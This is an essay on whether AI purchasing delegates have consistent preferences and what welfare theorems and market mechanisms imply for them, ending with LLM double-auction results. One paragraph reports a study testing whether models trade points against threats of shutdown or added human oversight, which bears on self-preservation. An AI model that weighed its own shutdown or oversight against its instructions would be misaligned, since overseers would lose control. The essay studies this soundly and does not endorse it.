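Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found some evidence that instability fades as models improve, as it should if it were a defect of weak models. They gave twenty models pairs of tasks and made each model start on the one it chose, so that the choice had a consequence. One experiment used questions like those people post on Quora, and another used professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark. More capable models produced fewer preference cycles. For the questions, the correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its rate of cycles was −0.67.

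Position bias, the tendency to favour whichever option comes first or last, explains part of this trend. Wang and colleagues randomised the order within each pair, so a model that always takes the first option is choosing at random, and random choices across three pairs produce a cycle one time in four. When they left out the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation for questions weakened only to −0.60. For the professional tasks it was −0.25 among the remaining thirteen models, which could easily be chance. They regard the full sample as more representative because a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause. A cycle also costs an agent's owner the same whatever its cause. But the full-sample result for the professional tasks is then little evidence about whether stronger models have better-formed preferences, since it may only show that they have less position bias.

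Reasoning seems to reduce position bias. Models that reasoned before answering showed, on average, about two fifths as much of it as the others on the questions, and about a quarter as much on the professional tasks. The single-letter replies in Buchanan and Foster's experiment may therefore show more position bias than an agent would have if it reasoned before buying.

### Several rankings in one model

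Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested and rejected the usual explanation for the remaining inconsistency, which is noise around one true ranking. They repeatedly presented every pair from each of four fifty-item lists to seven open-weight models, asking which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people or which isotope had the longer half-life. In nearly every combination of model and task, the answers violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than independent noise could explain, even when the prompt wording and option order stayed fixed.

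In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several coherent rankings and that each reply follows one of them. Condorcet's voting paradox shows how this can produce cycles. Suppose a model uses each of these rankings a third of the time: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. It will pick A over B in two thirds of trials, B over C in two thirds, and C over A in two thirds. Averaging more replies would not remove this cycle, because it comes from the mix of rankings rather than from noise.

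In most cases, a statistical model with several rankings predicted choices not used to fit it at least as well as a model with a single ranking. Multiple rankings do not explain every violation of strong stochastic transitivity, since Gemma 4 31B failed that test in the car dilemmas even though the method recovered only one ranking for it. The violations were modest on average, with the typical shortfall beyond what noise would produce ranging from almost zero to about nine percentage points across the models and tasks.

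Two of the four tasks have correct answers, so a cycle in either one reflects inconsistent judgments about facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for instance, placed Denver third among the fifty cities in some of its rankings and 41st in the most common one. A shopping agent could be similarly inconsistent about which laptop has the better battery, and its purchases would then make its preferences look unstable.

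### Which results conflict

Buchanan and Foster found nearly transitive rankings, while Chawla and colleagues found violations almost everywhere. Both can be right because they applied different standards. A model that picks A over B in 70% of trials, B over C in 80% and A over C in 75% has a transitive ranking by Buchanan and Foster's standard. It fails Chawla's standard, strong stochastic transitivity, which requires it to pick A over C in at least 80% of trials. The results also support each other, since a model whose strength of preference changes when a useless third option is added is unlikely to meet Chawla's standard. Ford and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which dollar amounts disagree most of the time but the preferred offer changes in at most one pair in eight.

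The fall in cycles also does not contradict Ford's results, because a chooser can avoid cycles altogether and still attach incompatible dollar amounts to its choices. Claude Opus 4.8, a later version of one of the most capable models in Wang's sample, failed 85% of the cross-format checks.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, reached a much more negative result, but they measured something else. They told models to maximise points in a game and attached a threat, such as shutdown or more human oversight, to the highest-scoring move. In one version, they instead offered free time for a lower-scoring move. They then varied the severity of the threat or the size of the reward. Only 5 of 48 combinations of model and consequence showed what they count as meaningful coherence, and in 26 the models made no detectable trade-off. However, a model that ignores every threat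 and takes the points is following its instructions, and its choices contain no cycle. The result is therefore hardly any evidence about whether models would buy consistently for someone else, though it does bear on whether they care what happens to them.

Researchers still disagree about whether a model has one ranking or several. Buchanan and Foster think their findings broadly support treating language models as agents with stable, measurable preferences, while Chawla and colleagues say it is incorrect to assume a single ordering. Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. A portfolio in the first experiment consists of two numbers, while a moral dilemma or a joke has many sides that people weigh differently. If so, a delegate that reorders printer paper by price and quality will mostly act as if it had one ranking, but a delegate that picks a gift or an apartment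 may not. Testing purchases for strong stochastic transitivity would help settle the matter, but none of these researchers did so.

The studies also differ in whose preferences they measured. Only Ford and colleagues described a person and asked the model to judge on that person's behalf, as a delegate would. The others measured what a model does without instructions about what to prefer. That matters for delegation too, because an owner's instructions always leave something open, and the model's own dispositions then shape what it does.

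### People are inconsistent too

Human traders also fail these tests, and economists have still built a successful theory on them, so it may seem unfair to hold software to a higher standard. The evidence on people is mixed. Ford and colleagues cite the psychologist Amos Tversky, who reported in 1969 that people make intransitive judgments. Later research found that such violations cluster among options of nearly equal value. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober found that gross violations are rare once the analysis allows for random error in people's answers. Buchanan and Foster report a similar result for language models.

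People's preferences are less consistent when money is involved, and how much they say they would pay depends on how the question is framed. In a 1971 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people chose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. A model does the same when it fails a cross-format check by reversing its choice. Ford and colleagues accept that people are inconsistent too, and suggest putting their questions to both people and models to see which depart further from a single utility function. Their own data can't be used for that comparison. Neither can the human answers in which Chawla and colleagues found three rankings of whom a runaway car should spare, because those answers came from many people and the rankings may belong to different individuals.

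Even if models turned out to be at least as consistent as people, delegation would change the effects of inconsistency. A woman who prefers one hotel in the morning and another in the evening chooses what she wants at the time. But if her AI agent switches between the hotels because of the order in which they are listed, the switch doesn't reflect any change in her preferences. The agent's inconsistency also adds to her own, since she may describe her wishes differently from day to day.

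Some of the variation comes from design decisions that the owner never sees. One designer may build a delegate that values each item and buys the one with the largest surplus over its price, while another's delegate may compare offers in pairs. By Ford's figures for Claude Opus 4.8, the two delegates would buy different things in about one comparison in eight, even with the same model and the same description of the owner. A person's answers also depend on framing, but nobody fixes the frame in advance for all of her purchases, as the designer does for a delegate.

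Sellers can test a delegate more thoroughly than they can test a customer. A shop gets only a few chances to learn how one shopper reacts to a decoy, an extra option that nobody would buy, and the shopper may notice the trick. Anyone with access to the delegate's model can show it the same list thousands of times, in every order and with every decoy, with no memory of earlier trials carried over. What the seller learns applies to every owner whose delegate runs on that model.

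However, developers can test and change a delegate before it buys anything. They can show it each pair of offers in both orders, or let it see its past choices so that a money pump becomes visible after one round. They can also train it. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two attitudes to risk, one almost neutral and one more cautious, and its choices closely matched the targets. The researchers picked a single number for each target, and an owner who wants the same training for choosing hotels or apartments would first have to supply the numbers.

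## Which classical results survive without a utility function

The first welfare theorem can hold even when traders' choices fit no utility function, because its proof uses preferences at only one step. But with such traders, the fact that an outcome is "efficient" may be very weak evidence that anyone is well off. Economists showed in the 1970s that an equilibrium can also exist without utility functions, though this requires stronger conditions.

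### The first welfare theorem, line by line

Let $x\succ_i y$ mean that trader $i$ would choose $x$ over $y$. Take an exchange economy in competitive equilibrium, with prices $p^*$ and bundles $x_i^*$. Suppose another feasible division gives every trader $i$ a bundle $x_i \succ_i x_i^*$. This supposition leads to a contradiction in four steps.

| Step | Statement | What the step uses |
|---|---|---|
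| 1 | $x_i\succ_i x_i^*$ for every trader | The supposition itself |
| 2 | $p^*\cdot x_i>p^*\cdot\omega_i$ for every trader | Each trader takes prices as given, cares only about its own bundle, and would choose nothing affordable over $x_i^*$ |
| 3 | $p^*\cdot\sum_i x_i>p^*\cdot\sum_i\omega_i$ | All traders face the same prices, so the inequalities add up |
| 4 | $p^*\cdot\sum_i x_i=p^*\cdot\sum_i\omega_i$ | The division is feasible, so it hands out exactly what the traders own |

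Steps 3 and 4 can't both be true, so no such division exists. This is the weak version of the theorem, in which no feasible change makes everyone strictly better off.

Preferences matter only in step 2, which requires that the trader prefer no affordable bundle to the one it chose. The trader may be unable to compare the other bundles with one another, or its preferences among them may form a cycle, so the proof needs neither completeness nor transitivity. It also doesn't need continuity, convexity, non-satiation or divisible goods. *Competitive Equilibrium with Indivisible Goods and Generic Budgets* (2017) compares total payments in the same way for goods that come only in whole units.

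The strong version also rules out changes that help one trader and leave the others just as well off. Its proof must also show that any bundle $y$ a trader considers at least as good as $x_i^*$ costs at least the trader's whole budget. The usual argument is by contradiction. If $y$ cost less, then by non-satiation some bundle $z$ close to $y$ would be better than $y$ and still affordable. Since $z$ is better than $y$ and $y$ is at least as good as $x_i^*$, the trader would prefer $z$ to $x_i^*$, which contradicts the choice of $x_i^*$.

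That last inference uses transitivity, which a delegate can easily violate. Suppose a delegate ignores differences of less than half an hour in delivery time. It prefers noon to 12:40 and treats 12:40 as equal to 12:20, but it doesn't prefer noon to 12:20. *Remarks on the first welfare theorem with nonordered preferences* (1985) gives an example in which the strong version fails without transitivity, although the preferences satisfy Debreu's non-satiation and convexity conditions. A stronger form of convexity restores the strong version. It usually says that if $y$ differs from $x$ and is at least as good, any mixture of the two is better than $x$. If some other $y$ at least as good as $x_i^*$ were affordable, a mixture of the two would be affordable too, and the trader would have chosen the mixture.

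### Equilibrium among traders without a ranking

The theorem is of little use if no equilibrium exists. Suppose a delegate picks hotel room A over B, B over C and C over A, and can afford any of the three. It has no best choice, because for each room there is another it would pick instead, so step 2 cannot begin.

Mas-Colell (1974), in *An equilibrium existence theorem without complete or transitive preferences*, found conditions that rule this out without requiring a ranking. HET Website's *Incomplete and Intransitive Preferences* presents three of them:

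- the bundles that a trader prefers to any given bundle form a convex set, so mixtures of them are also preferable to it;
- the trader never prefers a bundle to itself;
- preferences are continuous, so a trader who prefers $y$ to $x$ still does so after a small enough change in either.

The set of affordable bundles must also be closed, bounded and convex. The proof that a best choice exists comes from *Equilibrium in abstract economies without ordered preferences* (Shafer and Sonnenschein, 1975). For any two bundles $x$ and $y$, Shafer and Sonnenschein measure how far the pair must change before the trader stops preferring $y$ to $x$. This distance is zero if the trader doesn't prefer $y$ to begin with. For each $x$, they collect the affordable bundles with the largest distance and add all mixtures of those bundles. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that some bundle $x^*$ belongs to its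 own collection. If the trader preferred any affordable bundle to $x^*$, the largest distance would be positive, so the trader would prefer every bundle at that distance to $x^*$. By convexity, it would also prefer every mixture of them, including $x^*$ itself. No trader prefers a bundle to itself, so no affordable bundle is preferred to $x^*$.

Let A, B and C now be investment funds, with the delegate free to split its owner's money among them. If $x_A$, $x_B$ and $x_C$ are the shares in one portfolio and $y_A$, $y_B$ and $y_C$ those in another, suppose the delegate prefers $x$ to $y$ whenever

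$$x_Ay_B-x_By_A+x_By_C-x_Cy_B+x_Cy_A-x_Ay_C>0.$$

This delegate still picks all A over all B, all B over all C and all C over all A. But when $y$ puts a third in each fund, the terms on the left cancel for every $x$, so no allocation beats the equal split and the delegate has a best choice despite the cycle. Wayne Shafer introduced functions of this kind, which score pairs of bundles instead of scoring each bundle separately as a utility function does.

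This solution doesn't work for goods that can't be divided, such as hotel rooms. But Yamazaki (1978), in *An Equilibrium Existence Theorem without Convexity Assumptions*, proved that a large economy can have an equilibrium even if the sets of possible bundles have gaps. Some traders take more and others less, so total demand can match supply even if no trader can take the average amount. At the equilibrium price, however, many traders may be indifferent between two options, and the right share of them has to pick each one. A thousand delegates that run on the same model and favour the first option on a list might all pick the same one.

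Showing that each trader has a best choice doesn't yet prove that an equilibrium exists. One traditional method works out each trader's demand at every price and looks for a price at which total demand matches supply. *The Yannelis-Prabhakar Theorem on Upper Semi-Continuous Selections in Paracompact Spaces* (2020) points out that this may fail without transitivity, because the set of a trader's best bundles may not be convex. In one of the HET Website's examples, a trader who chooses a number between 0 and 1 has three best choices, 0, ½ and 1, and none in between. Arrow and Debreu had used another method, which treats the choice of prices and the choice of bundles as moves in one large game. As Bhowmik and Yannelis recount, Shafer and Sonnenschein extended Debreu's theorem on such games to players without ordered preferences. Gale and Mas-Colell (1975), in *An equilibrium existence theorem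 for a general model without ordered preferences*, proved existence in the same year and published corrections in 1979. McKenzie (1981), in *The Classical Theorem on Existence of Competitive Equilibrium*, removed transitivity from the demand method too, using a mapping of total demand.

In *Classical welfare theorems with non-transitive and non-complete preferences*, Fon and Otani (1979) extended the efficiency results to these preferences. The second theorem again depends on convexity and continuity. Its proof requires prices at which everything the traders prefer to the intended division costs more than they have. Such prices exist if the preferred bundles form convex sets, even if the traders cannot rank the bundles within them.

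*Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences* (2018) argues that the other assumptions of an existence theorem often imply completeness and transitivity, so a theorem that drops these two may still require traders to rank all bundles. For example, if the set of possible bundles has no gaps and a trader's preferences are transitive and continuous in a strong enough sense, the trader can compare every bundle with every other.

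### Buyers who choose at random

Gary Becker argued in 1962 that average demand falls when a price rises even if buyers choose at random, because a higher price shrinks the set of things they can afford. Suppose a buyer with a budget $m$ for two goods is equally likely to choose any point on the budget line. On average the buyer spends half the budget on good 1 and buys $m/(2p_1)$ units of it, so doubling the price halves the average purchase. A single buyer may buy more after the price rises, but the average purchase across a large crowd will almost never increase.

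The fall isn't only due to buyers becoming poorer. Suppose the price rises from $p_1$ to $p_1'$ and every buyer gets enough extra money to afford the old average bundle. The new average purchase is

$$\frac{m}{4p_1}+\frac{m}{4p_1'},$$

which is still less than $m/(2p_1)$. Becker made a similar argument for creatures of habit, who keep buying the same bundle for as long as they can afford it. When the price of a good rises, those who have to change are mostly those who were buying a lot of it.

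Random buyers can even reproduce the demand of perfect optimisers. Imagine the two-trader economy with a thousand owners of each type, all with the utility function $\sqrt{x_1x_2}$, and let every delegate pick a random point on its budget line. An optimising owner spends half the budget on each good, and the random delegates do the same on average. The market therefore clears at a price very close to 1, as before. At that price each owner has a budget of 10, and a delegate that spends $s$ on good 1 brings home $s$ units of good 1 and $10-s$ of good 2. The owners' average utility is

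$$\frac{1}{10}\int_0^{10}\sqrt{s(10-s)}\,ds=\frac{10\pi}{8}\approx 3.93.$$

With optimising delegates it would be 5. Giving every owner five units of each good would be feasible, harm nobody and help nearly everyone, so the random outcome is inefficient for the owners. Yet prices, total sales and the average bundle are practically the same in both economies, so an economist with only those figures couldn't tell them apart.

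Balasko and Tvede (2009), in *General Equilibrium without Utility Functions*, show how much of the theory depends only on demand. If $f_i(p,w_i)$ is what trader $i$ buys at prices $p$ with wealth $w_i$, the equilibrium condition is

$$\sum_i f_i(p,\,p\cdot\omega_i)=\sum_i\omega_i,$$

with no mention of why anyone buys anything. They assume that demand is smooth, that traders spend their whole budget, and that purchases respond to prices in a suitably regular way. When the amounts traded are small, the economy then has a single equilibrium, which is stable under two standard models of price adjustment.

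The regularity condition excludes some algorithms. For example, a delegate that treats a high price as a sign of quality may buy more when the price goes up. Becker's argument doesn't cover that delegate either, since it assumes that buyers don't favour any part of the budget line.

### Efficient by which standard

In step 2 of the proof, $\succ_i$ is whatever relation governed the choice. When a delegate chooses, the theorem establishes efficiency by the delegate's relation, which is a weaker result when that relation ranks fewer bundles. Suppose each delegate in the two-trader economy would choose one bundle over another only if it contained more of both goods. A's delegate starts with ten units of good 1 and can't afford more than ten at any positive price, so it doesn't prefer any affordable bundle to its starting one. The same is true of B's delegate. They don't trade, and this is an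 equilibrium. It is also efficient by the delegates' relation, as is every other division of the goods, because nobody can get more of both unless someone else gets less of both. Each owner gets a utility of zero, although trade would have given each of them 5.

When the delegates' preferences form a cycle, no outcome is efficient. Suppose that Ann has hotel room A, Ben has B and Carla has C, and that each of their delegates prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If Ann takes C, Ben takes A and Carla takes B, every delegate gets a room it prefers. All three delegates gain again if Ann then takes B, Ben takes C and Carla takes A. A third trade of the same kind returns everyone to their original room, although every delegate preferred the result of each trade to the room it had before. If the hotel charges for each change, all three owners are worse off.

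Suppose instead that the cycle comes from a mix of rankings, as Chawla and colleagues proposed for language models. Whether the outcome is efficient then depends on which ranking each delegate is using. If Ann's delegate uses A-B-C, Ben's uses B-C-A and Carla's uses C-A-B, everyone has their favourite room and the outcome is efficient. If Ann's uses B-C-A, Ben's uses C-A-B and Carla's uses A-B-C, the same rooms are now everyone's least favourite, and a three-way exchange would give each delegate its favourite. If the wording of a prompt or the time of day affects which ranking a delegate uses, it also affects whether the outcome counts as efficient.

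### Unambiguous choice

Economists faced much the same problem with people who choose inconsistently. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) keep only the comparisons on which a person's choices never conflict. Roughly, a person unambiguously chooses $x$ over $y$ if they never choose $y$ when $x$ is available. An outcome is then efficient if no feasible change improves on it by these comparisons.

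Under weak assumptions this relation has no cycles, and the hotel example shows why. Suppose Ann's delegate picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and picks A when all three are available. It never picks B when A is available or C when B is available, so A ranks above B and B above C. But it has picked A when C was available and C when A was available, so neither of those two ranks above the other. Picking B or C from the full list would also leave one pair unranked and so break the cycle.

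Bernheim and Rangel's criterion leaves some options unranked, and they concede that it is "not universally discerning". This could be a severe limitation for language models. A delegate that always takes the first option on the list makes no unambiguous choices, so every outcome is efficient. Even a delegate that picks $x$ over $y$ in 99% of trials fails the test, because a single choice of $y$ leaves the pair unranked. One could refine the criterion by discarding choices that a model made without reasoning first, or by counting a comparison as settled above some percentage, but one would have to defend those decisions. Bernheim and Rangel also designed the criterion never to overrule a choice, but an owner might often want her delegate's choices overruled.

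### The opportunity criterion

Robert Sugden doubts that a coherent set of preferences lies behind people's choices. Collins explains in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage* that Sugden objects to behavioural economists' habit of treating people as rational beings wrapped in a layer of irrationality. In *The Opportunity Criterion*, Sugden (2004) therefore judges an economy by what people can get. Roughly, an economy meets his criterion if, for every feasible outcome that didn't occur, at least one person could have had their part of it but chose something else.

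When everyone trades at the same prices, this follows from the arithmetic in the first theorem, which doesn't require preferences. By step 4, the bundles in a feasible division together cost exactly as much as all the traders can spend. The bundles can't all be over budget, so at least one trader could have bought its part. In the two-trader economy, giving A eight units of each good and B two of each was feasible. At a price of 1 for each good, A couldn't afford its part, but B could have bought its part and had 6 left over.

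Sugden proved a more general result. In his model, rational arbitrageurs compete to make money from consumers who need not be rational, and in equilibrium the economy satisfies the opportunity criterion. Competition should also limit the money pump, since a seller who charges a dollar for each pointless swap can expect a rival to charge less. That protection seems weaker if only one seller has found a quirk in a widely used model. In a related result from 1993, Amartya Sen extended the first theorem from welfare to individual freedom (Tadenuma and Xu, 2012, *Extensions of the Fundamental Welfare Theorems in a Non-Welfaristic Framework*).

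Sugden's criterion has critics even where people buy for themselves. *Taking psychology seriously* considers it a step in the right direction but says it still makes too little use of what psychologists know about human agency. Another problem is that the economy with random delegates meets the criterion, because each owner's budget would have bought five units of each good, yet the owners' average utility is 3.93.

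Sugden could reply that people are responsible for what they do with their opportunities, and that it isn't an economist's job to grade their choices. I see no easy way to extend that reply to delegates. Ann's delegate saw three rooms, but Ann saw none of them. If the delegate picked badly, she passed up an opportunity only in the sense that she had appointed it. She may well be legally responsible for the booking, but it is much less clear that she had the opportunity in the sense Sugden values. Delegation has one advantage over ordinary irrationality, which is that an economist can ask the delegate's owner whether she likes the room. An economist who doubts that a shopper has real preferences has nobody else to ask.

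### Perrier on the second theorem

*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier 2026) applies the problem of several rankings to the second welfare theorem. In its model, an AI system has "superposed" preferences if it has a complete and transitive ranking in each context but no single acceptable ranking fits its choices across all contexts. To judge the system's welfare, an institution needs a "welfare selector", a rule that determines which ranking counts in which context.

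In the earlier example of the second theorem, a transfer of six units of good 2 from B to A, followed by trade at a price of 1, gave A eight units of each good and B two. Suppose A's delegate switches to a ranking under which it spends three quarters of its budget on good 1. With the same transfer, the market clears at a price of 2.6, and B ends up with the intended two units of good 2 but only about 0.77 units of good 1.

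Perrier requires the selector to be stable. Rankings may differ between contexts, but they must all agree on which affordable bundles, if any, are better than the intended one. This is one of seven conditions. Others are that institutions settle which AI systems' welfare counts, that they can check what the systems actually do, and that nobody manipulates a trader's preferences between the transfer and the trading. The standard proof of the theorem needs these conditions, but Perrier doesn't show that they are sufficient, and he leaves open whether another proof could do without them.

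The conditions are useful as a checklist, but much of the theorem follows directly from its definitions. If an intended bundle must be the best affordable one in every relevant context, no ranking in use can favour another affordable bundle. The condition on selectors is also too broad as stated. Perrier applies it to every AI system with superposed preferences, but his definition of a successful transfer scheme constrains only the choices of those whose welfare counts, so it requires nothing of a delegate with no welfare of its own. Requiring the delegate to choose what is best for its owner could fix this, but then the owner's ranking would determine the choice and the delegate would need no selector.

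The model also doesn't fit the evidence for multiple rankings very well. Perrier assumes that a system's choice depends only on the context, so a rule can match each context to a ranking. Chawla and colleagues found that AI models' choices pointed to several rankings even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed. A rule based on context can't predict which of these rankings the next reply will follow.

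### A general equilibrium of orchestrated agents

In *A General Equilibrium Theory of Orchestrated AI Agent Systems*, Garnier (2026) claims that both welfare theorems hold for an economy inside a computer system. The only consumer is an orchestrator, a program that decides which AI agents handle each part of a job. The agents are firms whose products are quality, speed and similar measures of performance over time. The orchestrator chooses the probability of each route through the agents to maximise a welfare function $W$, subject to a budget.

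With only one consumer, efficiency means little more than that the orchestrator can't get a higher $W$. Garnier assumes that $W$ exists and is well behaved, so the model is no evidence that the classical results hold without a utility function. The model also leaves out the system's owner, whose idea of a good result may differ from $W$.

The assumptions about $W$ also contradict each other. Garnier requires $W$ to be continuous and locally non-satiated, where local non-satiation means that a better routing policy exists arbitrarily close to any given one. But the possible policies are lists of probabilities that add up to one, and any continuous function on such a set reaches a maximum. No policy is better than the one at the maximum, so a continuous $W$ cannot be locally non-satiated.

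The existence proof has a separate gap. Garnier defines a rule that repeatedly adjusts production, prices and routing, and uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that the rule leaves some combination of the three unchanged. He then treats this combination as an equilibrium in which the orchestrator maximises $W$. However, $W$ does not appear in the rule. Routing depends on the agents' revenues, through a formula that gives every route some probability, so a policy can stay unchanged without maximising $W$. A different proof might close this gap. Dropping non-satiation would remove the contradiction, but Garnier uses that assumption to show that the orchestrator spends its whole budget. The agents in the model only maximise profit at the given prices, and Garnier lists agents with objectives of their own among the open problems.

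## How prices are found when algorithms trade

Arrow and Debreu proved that equilibrium prices exist, and Mas-Colell and others extended the proof to traders who cannot rank every bundle, but none of them showed how a market would reach those prices. Walras had proposed an auctioneer who adjusts prices until supply equals demand, but this process fails to reach equilibrium even in some very simple economies. The double auction, in which traders name the prices themselves, works very well with people and even with programs that bid at random. It has so far worked less well with AI agents.

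### An auctioneer who adjusts prices

Walras called his procedure *tâtonnement*, French for groping. An auctioneer announces a price for every good, and the traders report how much they would buy and sell at those prices. The auctioneer raises the price of every good in short supply, lowers the price of every good in surplus, and asks again. Nobody trades until every market clears. If $z_j(p)$ is the excess demand for good $j$, meaning demand minus supply, the rule is

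$$\frac{dp_j}{dt}=z_j(p).$$

In the two-trader economy, where good 2 costs 1 and good 1 costs $p$, the excess demand for good 1 is $5/p-5$. It is positive when $p$ is below 1 and negative when $p$ is above 1, so the price always moves towards its equilibrium value of 1. But a program would change the price in steps, and whether the price settles at 1 depends on their size. Suppose the program adds $k$ times the excess demand to the price at each step. Close to equilibrium, each step multiplies the remaining error by $1-5k$. With $k=0.1$, the error halves at each step. With $k=0.5$, each step overshoots the equilibrium and leaves an error 1.5 times as large on the other side.

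Smaller steps don't always help. In 1960 Herbert Scarf constructed an economy with three goods in which prices circle forever, even if they adjust continuously. Each of its three traders owns one unit of one good. The owner of good 1 wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts, the owner of good 2 wants goods 2 and 3, and the owner of good 3 wants goods 3 and 1. The excess demand for good 1 is then

$$z_1=\frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2}+\frac{p_3}{p_1+p_3}-1,$$

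and the other two follow the same pattern. If all three prices are equal, every market clears. But Walras's rule never changes the sum $p_1^2+p_2^2+p_3^2$, because the traders spend exactly what they earn and so $\sum_j p_jz_j=0$. A little algebra shows that it never changes the product $p_1p_2p_3$ either. Suppose the auctioneer starts with prices of 1, 1 and 2. The squares add up to 6 and the product is 2. Three equal prices whose squares add up to 6 would each be $\sqrt2$, and their product would be about 2.83. The prices therefore can't ever become equal. Nobody in this economy bluffs or miscalculates, and all three traders take prices as given.

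Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu proved in the early 1970s that utility maximisation does almost nothing to rule out cases like Scarf's. If a list of excess demands varies continuously with prices, stays the same when all prices double, and always has a total value of zero, then some economy of well-behaved utility maximisers produces exactly those excess demands, as long as no price gets too close to zero. That economy needs no more traders than there are goods. With three or more goods, Walras's rule can therefore send prices along almost any path. Inoua and Smith stress that even the law of demand, by which people buy less of a good when its price rises, does not follow from individual rationality.

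The theorem allows traders to have any tastes and endowments, but demand in a real population may be more regular. Becker's random buyers obeyed the law of demand as a group because they differed from one another, and in the 1980s Werner Hildenbrand and Jean-Michel Grandmont derived similar results from the spread of incomes or tastes. If thousands of delegates run on one model and share its quirks, they will have less of the variety on which these results depend.

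Delegates would remove one practical objection to Walras's procedure, since software can answer thousands of price queries before anyone trades. But a delegate told to get the best deal still has an incentive to misreport its demand to the auctioneer. Sunder, in *The importance of structural rationality*, cites Leonid Hurwicz's 1972 result that traders can gain by doing this. Real markets also have no auctioneer, so Inoua and Smith ask where prices come from if everyone takes them as given.

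### People in a double auction

In a double auction, the traders supply the prices. Buyers post bids and sellers post asks. The spread is the difference between the highest standing bid and the lowest standing ask. A buyer who bids at least as much as the lowest ask crosses the spread and trades at once. Stock exchanges and many commodity and electricity markets work roughly this way.

Vernon Smith tested the procedure on people in experiments published in 1962. In one of them, 11 buyers and 11 sellers traded a fictitious good. Each buyer had a private limit, the most he could profitably pay, and each seller had a private cost. The limits and the costs both ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Supply equals demand at a price of $2.00, with six trades, but no trader could have worked that out from his own limit or cost alone.

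The best pairing in this market, a buyer with a limit of $3.25 and a seller with a cost of $0.75, is worth $2.50. The next five are worth $2.00, $1.50, $1.00, $0.50 and zero, so the total gains from trade are $7.50. Allocative efficiency is the share of this total that the traders realise.

Smith's subjects found the equilibrium price within a few rounds. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) reproduces figures showing that the average price was $1.80 in the first round and $2.03 in the fifth. The typical distance of a trade from the equilibrium price fell from 11.8% to 3.5% of that price, or from about 24 cents to 7 cents. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes Smith's markets as nearly fully efficient almost from the start, even with few traders. Economists have repeated the experiment many times with similar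 results.

### Programs that bid at random

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder came to doubt that cleverness explains how people reach equilibrium while teaching a class on program trading, which Sunder had set up at Carnegie Mellon after the stock market crash of 1987. They ran a double auction with six buyers and six sellers, in which theory predicted a price between $82 and $86. Students who traded by hand settled in that range quickly. Programs that the students wrote also reached it, but more slowly and with larger price swings.

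The students then asked their teachers to enter a program too, and the teachers entered one with a single line of code. Sellers asked a random price between their cost and $200, and buyers bid a random price between zero and their limit. These "zero-intelligence" traders had no memory or strategy and were not designed to maximise anything. Their prices varied more than those of people or the students' programs but still settled near the predicted range. Efficiency was around 99%, almost the same as with human traders. Sunder says he and Gode spent months checking for a bug.

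The rules of the auction explain this result. A market can lose gains from trade in three ways: traders accept losing deals, they fail to agree on profitable ones, or the wrong traders take part. The limit on each program's bids prevents losing deals, and Aldridge notes that random traders without it don't reach high efficiency.

Repeated bidding makes failures to agree rare. Suppose a buyer with a limit of $1 and a seller with a cost of zero each name one random price up to $1. The bid covers the ask only half the time, so expected efficiency is 50%. If they can try ten times, they fail to trade less than 0.1% of the time.

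To see why the wrong traders seldom do much harm, suppose that one buyer values the only unit on sale at $1 and a huge crowd of rivals each value it at $\beta$ dollars. Everyone bids at random up to their own limit and the highest bid wins. Somebody in the crowd will bid almost $\beta$, so the $1 buyer wins only by bidding more than that, which happens with probability $1-\beta$. If a rival wins instead, the market still realises $\beta$ of the possible dollar. Expected efficiency is

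$$(1-\beta)\cdot 1+\beta\cdot\beta=1-\beta+\beta^2,$$

which is never below 75%. Rivals who value the unit far less rarely win it, and rivals who often win it value it almost as much. When sellers name prices at random too, and everyone can keep trying, Sunder puts the floor at 81%.

These results have limits. Efficiency measures the total gains from trade, not how they are divided. Sunder also reports that efficiency falls in a chain of linked markets if traders can hold inventories between them. The most important limit for delegates is that every zero-intelligence program knew exactly what the good was worth to its owner. The auction's rules made up for the programs' lack of strategy, but they could not have corrected a wrong valuation, and the models that Ford and colleagues tested gave conflicting valuations for the same owner.

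### AI agents in Smith's market

In 2026, Struski and colleagues ran Smith's market with language models as the traders. They kept the 11 buyers, the 11 sellers and the same private limits, and gave every agent its limit, so no agent had to work out its own valuation. They told each agent to maximise its profit and let it trade one unit per round. The computer repeatedly picked a random agent that had not yet traded and let it post an offer. A bid had to beat the standing bid, and an ask had to undercut the standing ask. A round lasted at most 300 turns. All 22 agents in a market ran on the same model, and the researchers ran the five-round experiment ten times for each of three models.

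| Traders | Trades in rounds 1 to 5 | Average price ($) | Dispersion (% of equilibrium price) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6, 3.8, 3.0, 2.2, 3.5 | 2.00, 1.87, 1.96, 2.13, 1.82 | 20.1, 22.1, 18.6, 18.8, 15.6 | 0.47, 0.59, 0.56, 0.36, 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4, 4.6, 3.9, 3.3, 4.1 | 1.94, 2.26, 2.18, 2.26, 2.24 | 24.7, 20.6, 25.7, 20.9, 28.1 | 0.83, 0.70, 0.66, 0.58, 0.72 |
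| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5, 5.7, 5.7, 5.8, 6.2 | 2.33, 2.29, 2.20, 2.19, 2.13 | 27.6, 18.2, 12.6, 13.6, 11.7 | 0.79, 0.86, 0.89, 0.89, 0.91 |
| People (Smith, 1962) | 5, 5, 5, 7, 6 | 1.80, 1.86, 2.02, 2.03, 2.03 | 11.8, 8.1, 5.2, 5.5, 3.5 | not given |

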